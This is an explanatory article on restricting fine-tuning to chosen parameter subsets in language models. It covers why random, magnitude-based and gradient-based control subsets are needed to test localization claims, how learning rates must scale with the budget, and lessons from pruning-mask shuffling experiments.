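# Random, magnitude and gradient-based parameter subsets as controls for localized interventions in neural networks

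## What does it mean to restrict a model's update to chosen parameters?

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply a signal before it passes to the next stage. Training sets the parameters' values. Further training usually changes all of them, but a researcher can instead change a few and keep the rest fixed. Sometimes the aim is only to save computing resources. Often, though, the researcher believes that certain parameters are responsible for a behaviour or a piece of knowledge, and so updates only those. Identifying these parameters is called localization.

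Updating only a localized set of parameters often gives good results, but updating a random set of the same size often does too, which makes the good results hard to interpret. Researchers therefore need control subsets, which contain the same number of parameters but are chosen without the localization being tested.

### The parts of a language model

Most of the relevant studies concern transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and refines the vectors through a stack of layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an activation as the vector at a given layer and token position. The model computes new activations for each prompt, using the same weights.

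Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block consists of several parallel heads. Each head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and moves information across in proportion. Its query and key weight matrices determine which positions count, and its value and output weight matrices determine what information moves. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) block handles each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and another matrix shrinks it back. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers often view this block as a memory, in which the expanding matrix detects a pattern and the shrinking matrix writes out the associated knowledge.

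*MechSparse* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) reports that Ministral-8B has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, vectors of length 4,096 and an inner MLP width of 12,288. The model therefore has 1,152 heads and 36 MLP blocks, and a single 4,096 × 12,288 MLP matrix holds about 50 million weights. In what follows, a component is any unit larger than a single weight: a head, an MLP block or one of their matrices.

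Training uses a measure of error called the loss. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. If the gradient is positive, increasing the weight raises the loss, so training lowers the weight. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, using a smaller dataset and for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter.

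### The masked update

To restrict the update, a researcher adds a mask: a list of zeros and ones, one entry per parameter. With θᵢ for the i-th parameter, η for the learning rate (the step size), mᵢ for the mask entry and gᵢ for the gradient, one training step is

new θᵢ = θᵢ − η × mᵢ × gᵢ

Ordinary gradient descent updates the parameters where the mask is one, and the parameters where it is zero stay fixed. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) use this rule in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, and *GEM* (2025) applies it matrix by matrix. The budget is the number or share of parameters that the mask leaves trainable.

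Take four weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a mask that freezes the middle two:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | Mask | After masked step | After full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| w₂ | −1.20 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| w₃ | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| w₄ | 0.10 | −4.0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a small step, the loss falls by roughly the learning rate times the sum of the squared gradients of the updated weights. The full step gives an estimated drop of 0.1 × (4 + 0.25 + 1 + 16) = 2.125. The masked step gives 0.1 × (4 + 16) = 2.0, or 94% of that drop, while updating half the weights. A mask that updated only w₂ and w₃ would give 0.125, about 6%.

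The second mask need not end up worse, because the estimate holds for only one step. The frozen weights w₁ and w₄ still take part in every computation, and over thousands of steps the trainable weights can adjust to them. The gradients also change during training.

Implementations usually compute the gradient for every parameter and then multiply it by the mask. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, do this with a mask drawn once and never changed, and they keep the optimizer's running averages only for the trainable parameters. Restricting the averages matters because common optimizers do more than subtract the gradient. Some also shrink every weight slightly at each step, and frozen weights must be exempt from that too.

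A mask can also change during training. *On the Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that selects the parameters with the largest gradients at the start and keeps that selection throughout training, and a dynamic version that selects again at every step. The dynamic version updates few parameters at a time but may have changed many by the end, so the same nominal budget restricts the two methods rather differently.

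Many studies restrict the update to chosen components and train it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights and adds a pair of small trainable matrices beside a large one. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), the output for an input x becomes θ₀x + θ_Bθ_Ax, where θ₀ is the frozen matrix and θ_A and θ_B are the small ones. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets their size. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the pair has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the original's 16.8 million. The mask determines which components get such a pair. The product of the two small matrices can shift any entry of the large one, though only in a few coordinated patterns, so a LoRA budget counts the added numbers but is a poor measure of how many original weights change in effect.

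### Locate, then update

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step procedure, "locate-then-update", that uses localization to choose the mask. The researcher first runs an interpretability method on the existing model, with data from the target task, to identify a set of critical components. The researcher then freezes everything else and trains on the target data.

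Restricted updates can be used for fine-tuning, editing and unlearning. Fine-tuning teaches the model a new skill. Editing replaces a fact stored in the model, such as who a company's chief executive is. Unlearning aims to remove an ability or knowledge, such as hazardous biological information, while leaving the rest of the model working. Localization is especially appealing for editing because people commonly assume, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes, that knowing where a fact is stored should tell us where to change it.

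Restricting an update to chosen parameters is meant to improve the result on the target, by concentrating training on the parameters that produce the relevant behaviour, and to limit damage elsewhere, because frozen weights cannot change. Zhang and colleagues combine these aims in a single objective, in which the masked change should minimize a loss on the target data plus a second loss, weighted by λ, for departing from the model's earlier behaviour on other data. They warn that the method depends on correct localization. If the mask misses the causal mechanism, training may fall short of the target, push the behaviour into other parts of the model or produce brittle side effects.

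The mask and the preservation loss both protect the old abilities in that formula, so comparing a localized update that has the preservation loss with a baseline that lacks it can't show whether the update's location matters. Freezing most of the parameters also doesn't require knowing which ones matter, since any mask with a budget of 1% holds the other 99% fixed.

### Ways of choosing the mask

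A selection rule scores parameters or components and uses the scores to choose which ones fill the budget. The selection is mechanistic when the scores come from causal tests or from circuits found in the model.

The basic causal test is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the output of one component, such as an MLP block, with its saved version. If the model's preference shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that block carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for each component. Because the prompts share their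 language and form, the test does not detect parts of the model that process only English or sentence structure.

To compare components, researchers quantify the effect of patching each one. Ha Xuan and colleagues start from a corrupted prompt, on which the model no longer gives the original answer, and measure how much of the lost performance a patch from the clean run restores. Suppose the log-probability of the right answer is −0.5 on the clean prompt and −4.5 on the corrupted one, and patching a certain head raises it to −1.5. The patch recovers 3 of the 4 lost units, so the head scores about 0.75. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results, for instance when a backup head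 takes over from a disabled one.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to score the parts of the network by causal importance and keep those above a threshold. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activations outside it with ones from a different input and checking whether the model's answers stay the same. A circuit that passes may not be the smallest or the only one that would. Assigning ones to the circuit's components and zeros to everything else turns it into a mask.

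Gradient scores take less computation, since one backward pass yields the gradient of every parameter. A simple rule is to train the parameters with the largest gradients, up to the budget. Iurada and colleagues instead score each parameter by its diagonal Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities, and train those with the *lowest* scores, reasoning that these interfere least with other tasks. Zhang and colleagues rate gradients as moderate evidence of causation, and patching and circuits as strong evidence that takes more computation to obtain. These categories overlap in practice, since fast versions of patching use gradients to estimate a patch's effect.

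Patching intervenes on activations, whereas a mask determines which weights an update can change. Showing that a head's output affects the answer does not establish that training the head's weights is the best way to change that answer. Ha Xuan and colleagues make the same distinction between control at inference time, which needs components whose manipulation has an immediate effect, and training, which needs components whose updates will be beneficial after many gradient steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether scores that identify good components for one purpose also do so for the other.

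### Three claims behind one good result

Suppose a localized update does well. The result may be taken as support for any of three claims.

- **Size:** a small update suffices, and may even beat a large one. Which parameters it uses makes no difference.
- **Cheap property:** the choice does matter, but a simple score captures what is good about it, such as the size of the weights or of their gradients.
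- **Mechanism:** the causal localization adds information that neither the small size nor the cheap score supplies.

Only the mechanism claim gives a reason to run the causal tests, which can be slow. On the GPU that Ha Xuan and colleagues used, ranking components by weight size took about 11 seconds, while their full patching procedure took about 1.7 hours. The size claim also has some support, since Adewuyi and colleagues matched full fine-tuning in a reinforcement-learning setting by updating a random 1% of the parameters.

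Localized updates are usually compared with full fine-tuning. Suppose full fine-tuning scores 70 on the target task and the localized update scores 82. The table gives three scenarios consistent with these scores. The random subset and the gradient subset (the parameters with the largest gradients) each contain the same number of parameters as the localized subset.

| Update | Case A | Case B | Case C |
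|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Localized subset | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Random subset | 82 | 74 | 74 |
| Gradient subset | 82 | 82 | 76 |

In case A, the whole 12-point gain comes from training fewer parameters. In case B, training fewer parameters adds 4 points and choosing them by gradient score adds the other 8, so the causal tests were unnecessary. Only in case C could part of the gain support the mechanism claim. There, 4 points come with the smaller budget, 2 more with the gradient score, and the remaining 6 only with the localized subset. A researcher who ran only the conditions in the first two rows could not tell these cases apart, however many times they repeated the experiment.

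Adding the random subset rules out case A but doesn't distinguish B from C, because localization leads by 8 points in both. The gradient subset separates them. Even in case C, the 6 points are only provisional evidence for the mechanism, because some other easily computed property might explain them. For example, the localized components might lie mostly in the middle layers, and a random draw from the same layers might do as well. The same reasoning applies to the claim of less damage, using scores for retained abilities instead of scores for the target.

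*Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares localized updates with full fine-tuning to show the overall effect of applying a localization, and with updates to randomly chosen parameters to show the effect of merely reducing the number of trainable parameters. On its logical-reasoning task, when the mask selected individual weights, accuracy was 69.27% with full fine-tuning, 87.49% with an update guided by a localization of the original model, and 88.31% with a random choice.

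## Why can training a random subset of parameters work?

On the logical-reasoning task above, updating randomly chosen weights beat full fine-tuning by 19 points, and this gain must come from the restriction itself. Random subsets have performed about as well as full fine-tuning in many other experiments, almost all on pretrained models, which have already learned from a very large general dataset.

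### Random masks with labelled examples

Earlier work mostly treated a random mask as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, traced much of that weakness to the learning rate. They fine-tuned OPT language models of three sizes (125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters) on 11 language tasks, with 1,000 training examples for each. The mask kept every weight with the same small probability and stayed fixed during training. It covered only the query and value matrices of the attention blocks, as did the LoRA baseline. For every method and task they tried six learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹, and kept the best. The scores are averages over the 11 tasks:

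| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Random 10% | Random 0.1% | Random 0.01% | Random 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 62.36 | 62.04 | 63.29 | 62.06 | 60.59 | 57.03 |
| OPT-1.3b | 70.16 | 70.81 | 71.67 | 70.88 | 70.34 | 66.68 |
| OPT-13b | 75.82 | 75.86 | 76.57 | 75.83 | 76.06 | 75.15 |

On OPT-125m, the smallest model, training a random 0.1% of the parameters ties with LoRA while training fewer than half as many parameters. At 0.001%, that model loses about five points, while the largest model, OPT-13b, loses less than one. Part of this difference arises because the budgets are percentages of the whole model, so 0.001% is about 1,250 weights in OPT-125m and 130,000 in OPT-13b.

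Training a random 10% of the parameters beats full fine-tuning on all three models, probably because a model that can change every weight overfits 1,000 examples more easily. But with all 27,300 training examples from MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, full fine-tuning of OPT-1.3b scores higher, at 81.2% against 80.1% for training a random 0.1% of the parameters.

*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin et al., 2025) tested newer models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. Its method, SpaRTA, trains a random subset of weights drawn from every layer except the token embeddings, which stay frozen, and fully trains a small new classification layer. Overfitting also decreased as fewer weights were trained. On IMDB film reviews, the base Mistral model reached 97.3% accuracy when SpaRTA trained a random 0.05% of its weights, against 97.4% for full fine-tuning and 97.1% for LoRA. But training the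 classification layer alone already gave 94.9%, so the random subset added only 2.4 points. Studies that add a trainable output layer need to report the result of training that layer alone, because otherwise any mask will seem effective on an easy task.

Random masking also works on the matrices that LoRA adds. *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) reports that randomly masked adapters match unmasked ones, provided the share of masked weights suits the task. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) cites results from an earlier method, RoSA, on mathematical reasoning, which is harder than most of the tasks above. With RoSA, a random mask outperformed LoRA, though a mask derived from a finished fine-tuning run did better still.

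### Random masks in reinforcement learning

Adewuyi and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of labelled examples. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. At a budget of 1% (99% sparsity), they trained 20 random subsets of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with about 4.9 million weights, and 20 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nearly all the subsets matched or beat full training on tasks that covered school and competition mathematics and sorting names alphabetically.

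Any two of these masks had a Jaccard similarity (shared weights divided by the weights in either mask) of about 0.005, the value expected by chance at a 1% budget. Two masks for the smaller model share about 49,000 weights. The expected number of weights common to all 20 masks is effectively zero. If training had to change a particular set of weights, most of these masks would have missed nearly all of it and failed. The experiment does not show whether a well-chosen mask could do better, or do as well with a smaller budget.

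Scattering the trained weights seems to help. Adewuyi and colleagues found that training a random 1% of the weights worked better than training only the first or only the last layer. When Xu and Zhang trained 0.001% of OPT-13b's parameters, its average score was 71.47 with whole matrix columns, down from 75.15 with scattered entries.

### Why the learning rate has to rise

Suppose a random mask leaves each weight trainable with probability r. In the earlier notation, a small step of plain gradient descent lowers the loss by about η Σ mᵢgᵢ². Since mᵢ equals one with probability r, the expected fall is

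r × η Σ gᵢ²

or r times the fall under full training. The four-weight example earlier shows the same thing: averaged over all six ways of choosing two weights out of the four, the estimated drop is 1.06, half of the full step's 2.125. To make the same expected progress per step, the masked run needs a learning rate of η/r. At a budget of 1% this is 100 times the usual rate.

Most of these experiments used Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each gradient by an estimate of its typical size, so every trainable weight moves by roughly η. The fall in loss then depends on the sum of the absolute gradients. A random mask also reduces this sum to r times its full value, so the factor 1/r still applies.

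The table compares this prediction with the best rates that Xu and Zhang found for OPT-13b on SST-2, a sentiment task, and with the rates that Adewuyi and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Share trained (r) | 1/r | OPT-13b, labelled examples | Qwen2.5-0.5B, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
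| 0.001% | 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | 5 × 10⁻³ |

The values in the OPT column fit the rule over five orders of magnitude, though Xu and Zhang tried only powers of ten, and the fit is looser on some of their other tasks. The values in the Qwen column fit the rule down to 0.1%, then fall below what it predicts at about the budgets where performance also collapses.

#### The cost of curvature

A step 100 times larger would normally wreck a training run. To see when it doesn't, add the next term of the approximation. Let Hᵢⱼ be the curvature, the rate at which the gradient of weight i changes as weight j moves. The change in loss after a masked step is about

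−η Σᵢ mᵢgᵢ² + (η²/2) Σᵢⱼ mᵢmⱼHᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ

Two different weights are both trainable with probability r². A weight paired with itself is trainable with probability r, and this difference produces an extra cost. Replacing η by η/r and taking the expectation gives

−η Σᵢ gᵢ² + (η²/2) [ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ + ((1 − r)/r) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢgᵢ² ]

Only the last sum differs from full training. It adds up each weight's squared gradient times its own curvature, the diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ, and multiplies the total by (1 − r)/r, which is 99 for r = 1%.

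Suppose one step of full training lowers the loss by 1.00 to first order and curvature adds back 0.10, so the loss falls by 0.90. If the diagonal entries account for 0.0001 of that 0.10, the masked step increases the curvature term by 99 × 0.0001, or about 0.01, and the loss still falls by 0.89. If they account for 0.01, the increase is 0.99 and the loss rises by 0.09. The larger step is therefore safe where the loss is nearly flat along each individual weight, even if it curves when many weights move together.

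In large networks, the mask may well add little to the increase in loss caused by curvature. If d weights contribute equally to one curved direction, the diagonal terms account for only 1/d of the increase from a full step, and the mask adds roughly that full increase divided by the number of trained weights. With 4.9 million trained weights, this addition is negligible. At the other extreme, where every weight has its own separate curvature, the diagonal terms account for all of the increase, and the masked step makes it 100 times as large.

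Xu and Zhang measured the largest curvature among the trainable weights and found that it fell as the budget shrank. For linear regression with many more weights than examples, they also proved that the curvatures shrink roughly in proportion to r, so the largest stable learning rate grows as 1/r. When they kept the learning rate small but trained for more epochs, accuracy kept rising, which means that the subset could fit the task and the earlier runs with small learning rates had stopped too soon.

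A small budget limits how many weights change, but the larger steps mean the total change can still be large, which weakens claims about limited damage. In one rescaled step at r = 1%, each trained weight moves 100 times as far as it would in full training. Because only 1% of the weights move, the overall distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) is about ten times as large. Xu and Zhang's finished models were also farther from the starting point at smaller budgets.

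Similar learning-rate rules appear in networks where most weights are missing rather than frozen. According to *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024), sparser networks usually train best at higher learning rates, because having fewer weights shrinks the signals and gradients. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), dividing the ordinary learning rate by the fraction of weights that were active gave the best results for a 1.92-billion-parameter model. Frozen weights still carry signals, so these results are only analogous and do not test the derivation.

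### Low dimension, spare parameters and interchangeable solutions

The right learning rate helps only if some setting of the subset's parameters performs well. Researchers have offered several overlapping explanations for why a random subset usually has such a setting.

#### Fine-tuning needs few dimensions

Suppose a task requires one output to rise by 1, and increasing any one of a million weights raises that output by the same amount. Full training could increase every weight by a millionth. Training a random 1% could achieve the same result by increasing each of those 10,000 weights by a ten-thousandth, regardless of which 10,000 were chosen. Real tasks have more than one requirement, but the argument still holds as long as the requirements are few and many weights affect each of them.

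Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated how few. They trained a short list z of d numbers and set the model's weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the pretrained model and P a fixed random projection that spreads the d numbers over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension d₉₀ is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. For RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, they estimated 207 for recognizing paraphrases and 774 for recognizing duplicate questions. The much smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. The dimension fell as pretraining went on, and harder tasks had higher ones.

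These trends fit the results for random masks, which also work with smaller budgets in larger models. The numbers are compatible too, since OPT-125m kept 91% of its full fine-tuning average with about 1,250 trained weights. But the 90% threshold is lenient for yes-or-no tasks, where guessing already gives about 50%. More importantly, the projection moves every weight, and a mask is the special case in which each trained number controls exactly one. Low intrinsic dimension alone doesn't guarantee that a random set of single weights can supply the needed directions.

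Reinforcement learning may need even fewer dimensions. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 parameters, using a very small form of LoRA, and brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

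Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result similarly. Their training method keeps each step's change in the model's output probabilities small, and they argue that only a few directions in weight space affect those probabilities much. If each direction is spread over many weights, a random mask can approximate all of them. They estimated about 44 such directions from 150 gradients of the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

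That estimate is weak support because 150 gradients can span at most 150 directions. It also fits the observed threshold badly. A mask would need perhaps a few hundred weights to cover 44 directions, but performance had already dropped sharply at about 49,000 weights. The mismatch could arise because the needed directions shift during training, or because the optimizer fails to find solutions that exist. The paper also did not test whether the important directions are spread over many weights.

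#### More weights than constraints

An overparameterized model has many more weights than its training data can determine. In linear regression, 1,000 examples give 1,000 equations, and almost any set of 1,000 or more independent weights can satisfy them. Freezing the other weights removes the solutions nearest the starting weights but leaves more distant ones.

Xu and Zhang's measurements of curvature and distance test this account most directly, and both match its predictions. However, comparing the number of trainable weights with the number of examples is only a rough guide for a real network. On the full MultiRC data, training a random 0.01% of OPT-1.3b, about 130,000 weights for 27,300 examples, reached 74.5%, well below the 81.2% from full fine-tuning. Xu and Zhang argue that pretraining also matters, because a sparse random mask leaves too little capacity to pretrain a model but enough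 to adapt one that already has useful features.

#### Many solutions close by

In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that training any sufficiently wide slice of a pretrained network, meaning a contiguous set of rows or columns of a weight matrix, can reduce the loss on a new task. They expect this because different slices of a matrix have similar eigenvalues, and because the frozen features already concentrate on a few directions useful for the task.

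They checked the first condition on RoBERTa-base and found very little variation between slices. Accuracy stayed within one point when they moved the trained slice to different positions. Selecting slices by an importance score based on weight size also made almost no difference. If the account is right, a damaged or poorly suited pretrained model should need wider slices, and their experiments were consistent with this.

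The theory behind the *Universal Winning-Slice Hypothesis* proves less than the name suggests. A slice "wins" locally if updating it lowers the loss at all, which holds for nearly any weights with a non-zero gradient. The theorem also assumes that every slice overlaps with the directions that the task needs. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes mostly from the position experiments. Their good results with contiguous slices also fit poorly with the performance losses that Xu and Zhang saw when training whole columns, although those losses were largest at far smaller budgets.

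*Neural Thickets* (2026) provides a different kind of evidence, without using gradients. It adds random noise to a pretrained model many times, keeps the versions that score best on a task and combines their answers by vote. This competed with standard reinforcement-learning methods in large models, but improved versions of small models were extremely rare. If good solutions are so dense around a large pretrained model, it is less surprising that training a random subset of parameters can find one.

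Later experiments weaken this inference. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on GSM8K with 300 noisy versions of each of 18 models. It found improved versions of 12 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 best candidates still helped on new problems. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output scores. On most reasoning tasks this matched or beat the noisy weights, so the original gains may come from generating varied answers and voting on them. The 20 successful masks of Adewuyi and colleagues are better evidence for interchangeable solutions, since each came from training a single model, without voting.

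### Where random subsets fail

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, performance held up reasonably well with as few as 0.05% of the weights trained, but dropped sharply at 0.01%. Runs with random masks also collapsed altogether more often than runs with full training.

The budget at which this happens depends on the task. When only 0.001% of OPT-125m's parameters were trained, sentiment accuracy fell only from 88.1 to 84.7, but the score on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage, fell from 62.4 to 41.9. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) reports that masks chosen by a gradient-based score clearly beat random ones at every budget.

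Training a random subset seems to work less well in small models, though the evidence is confounded by the learning rate. Rios and colleagues trained a random 0.037% of the parameters in the base Gemma 2B model on several language tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 57.8%, compared with 69.0% for LoRA and 60.3% for training only the output layer. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement scored from 0 for guessing to 100, it scored 42.1, compared with 61.7 for LoRA. The larger Mistral 7B, with a similar share of its parameters trained, came within two points of LoRA on both tasks.

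Gemma's loss on RTE was 0.69, the same as guessing between two answers with equal probability, so the model had hardly learned the task. Rios and colleagues' best learning rate for full fine-tuning of the same model on the film reviews was 10⁻⁵. Multiplying that by 1/r gives about 0.027, some 27 times the highest rate they tried, 10⁻³. RTE has only 2,182 training examples, and they trained for two epochs, so small updates had little time to add up. The subset may have been too small for the task, or it may have needed a higher rate. Using such a high rate throughout could destabilize the output layer, where all the weights are trained, so a fair test would probably use separate rates for the subset and the output layer.

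### How an untuned control flatters localization

The same problem can distort a comparison between a localized subset and a random one, because subsets with the same budget may need different learning rates. Let s be the share of the total squared gradient that falls on a mask's trainable weights. One small step of plain gradient descent on those weights lowers the loss by s times as much as a step of full training would. For a random mask, s is close to r, but it can be much larger for a mask that favours weights with large gradients.

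Suppose a localized mask and a random mask each select 1% of the parameters, and the localized mask captures 20% of the squared gradient while the random one captures about 1%. At the same learning rate, the localized run initially makes 20 times as much progress per step. To match the initial progress of full fine-tuning, the localized run needs about 5 times the usual learning rate, and the random run needs about 100 times. If a researcher reuses the rate from full fine-tuning for both, or tunes it only for the localized mask, the random run may not finish learning. In the earlier example, a random subset that would score 82 at its own best rate might score 74, and case A would then appear to favor localization even though location makes no difference there.

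*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) may contain an example of this. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. The experiment first trained the whole model, noted which weights had changed, and then restarted with only those weights trainable. On a reasoning benchmark, the restarted run peaked at 35.10%, close to full training at 35.52%, while training a random subset of the same size peaked at 32.92%. The ranking was the same for a second model, with peaks of 54.24% for the restarted run, 55.72% for full training and 52.30% for the random subset.

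The paper concludes that the choice of weights matters, as well as their number. However, all the runs used the same training configuration, and weights that changed during full training are likely to carry much of the gradient. The shared learning rate would then suit the learned mask better than the random one. The gap of about two points could reflect the choice of weights, the learning rate or both, and trying several rates for each mask would help separate these effects. The rates should extend well above those that suit full fine-tuning. If the random subset does best at the highest rate tried, its score is only a lower bound on its best possible score.

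## How are the random, magnitude and gradient control subsets built and matched?

Tuning the learning rate separately for each subset makes the comparison fairer, but the control may still contain more parameters than the localized subset or lie in different layers. In either case, we can learn little about location from a difference in their scores.

The selection rules for controls all follow the same steps:

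1. Decide which parameters are eligible, for instance all attention and MLP matrices but no embeddings.
2. Give each eligible parameter a score.
3. Rank the scores, either across the whole model (global ranking) or separately within each weight matrix.
4. Set the mask to one for the highest-scoring parameters until they fill the budget, and to zero for the rest.

Each control subset should have the same eligible parameters and budget as the localized subset. The examples below use a budget of two and a toy model with one attention matrix (a₁ to a₄) and one MLP matrix (m₁ to m₄).

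| Weight | Value | Gradient | Size of gradient × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| a₂ | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| a₃ | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| m₁ | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| m₂ | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| m₃ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| m₄ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

### Random subsets

For a global random subset, each score is a random number, and the steps above fill the budget exactly. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (Bhardwaj, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a common alternative, Bernoulli sampling, which selects each weight independently with the same probability, so the size of the subset varies from draw to draw. For a matrix of 50 million weights and a 1% budget, the size typically differs from the expected 500,000 by only about 700 weights. The variation matters more when the units are a few dozen heads. In the toy model, selecting each weight with a probability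 of one quarter gives exactly two weights only 31% of the time.

A global random draw selects parameters from each matrix in proportion to the matrix's size. In Ministral-8B, the MLP blocks hold nearly four fifths of each layer's weights, so most of a global random subset comes from those blocks, whereas the localized subset may lie mainly in the attention heads of a few layers.

A layer-matched random subset removes that difference. The researcher counts how many parameters the localized mask selects in each matrix, then draws the same number at random from that matrix. Randomly shuffling all the entries of the localized mask within each matrix is equivalent. Shuffling across a whole layer would move selections between attention and MLP. In the toy model, a global draw has 28 possible pairs, while a matched draw has 16 if the localized subset contains one weight from each matrix.

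When a localization method selects whole heads, the control should too. Xu and Zhang got worse results from training whole matrix columns than from training scattered weights, so a control made of scattered weights could have an advantage unrelated to location.

When whole components are matched by layer and type, the control must include the same MLP blocks as the localization, because each layer has only one. If a mask contains 20 heads and 10 MLP blocks, its layer-matched control shares all 10 blocks, so the comparison tests only the choice of heads. To test the blocks as well, researchers can draw them from a band of neighbouring layers or use smaller units, such as the rows and columns inside each block.

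Some overlap also arises by chance. If the localized mask selects 40% of a layer's heads, a matched random draw will on average include 40% of those heads. This makes the two results more similar, so a researcher should report the overlap and, when it is large, add a control drawn only from heads outside the mask.

### What shuffling showed in pruning research

Researchers first used within-layer shuffling to test pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) had proposed pruning a network before training it. The method multiplies each weight by its gradient, keeps the weights with the largest absolute products, and deletes the rest. The paper argued that this identifies the connections that matter for the task.

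Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, tested SNIP and three other methods on image classifiers and found that the benefit came from the share of weights each method kept in each layer, rather than from which weights it kept there. On ResNet-18, SNIP could delete 89.3% of the weights before accuracy fell, while global random pruning could delete only 20%. But when they shuffled SNIP's mask within each layer, accuracy stayed the same, and the other methods' masks did as well or better after shuffling. A researcher who had compared SNIP only with global random pruning would have wrongly credited the individual connections.

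The same experiments explain why pruning the smallest weights worked before training. Standard initialization draws each layer's weights from a distribution with a different spread, so a global magnitude ranking keeps more weights in some layers than in others. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) independently reached a similar conclusion. They also tested whether the task data mattered by choosing the mask with random labels and scrambled pixels, then training the pruned network on the real images. These networks did as well as those whose masks were chosen using the real data. They then chose the weights at random instead of scoring them, using a simple formula that kept a smaller share of weights in deeper layers. With 98% of the weights removed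 from a ResNet32, this reached 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, compared with 87.9% for SNIP and 89.2% for GraSP, another method that prunes before training.

These results depend on pruning at initialization. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling reduced accuracy when they pruned a trained network by weight size. When they applied the early methods later in training, most produced more accurate networks, and their masks became more sensitive to shuffling. Singh and Liu's *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?* (2021) partly explains why shuffling matters so little at initialization, where it barely changes the distribution of the remaining weights. The method in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) prunes early in training and beats shuffled versions of its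 own masks, especially when few weights remain. Its layer profile resembles that of other methods, so its advantage probably comes from which individual weights it keeps.

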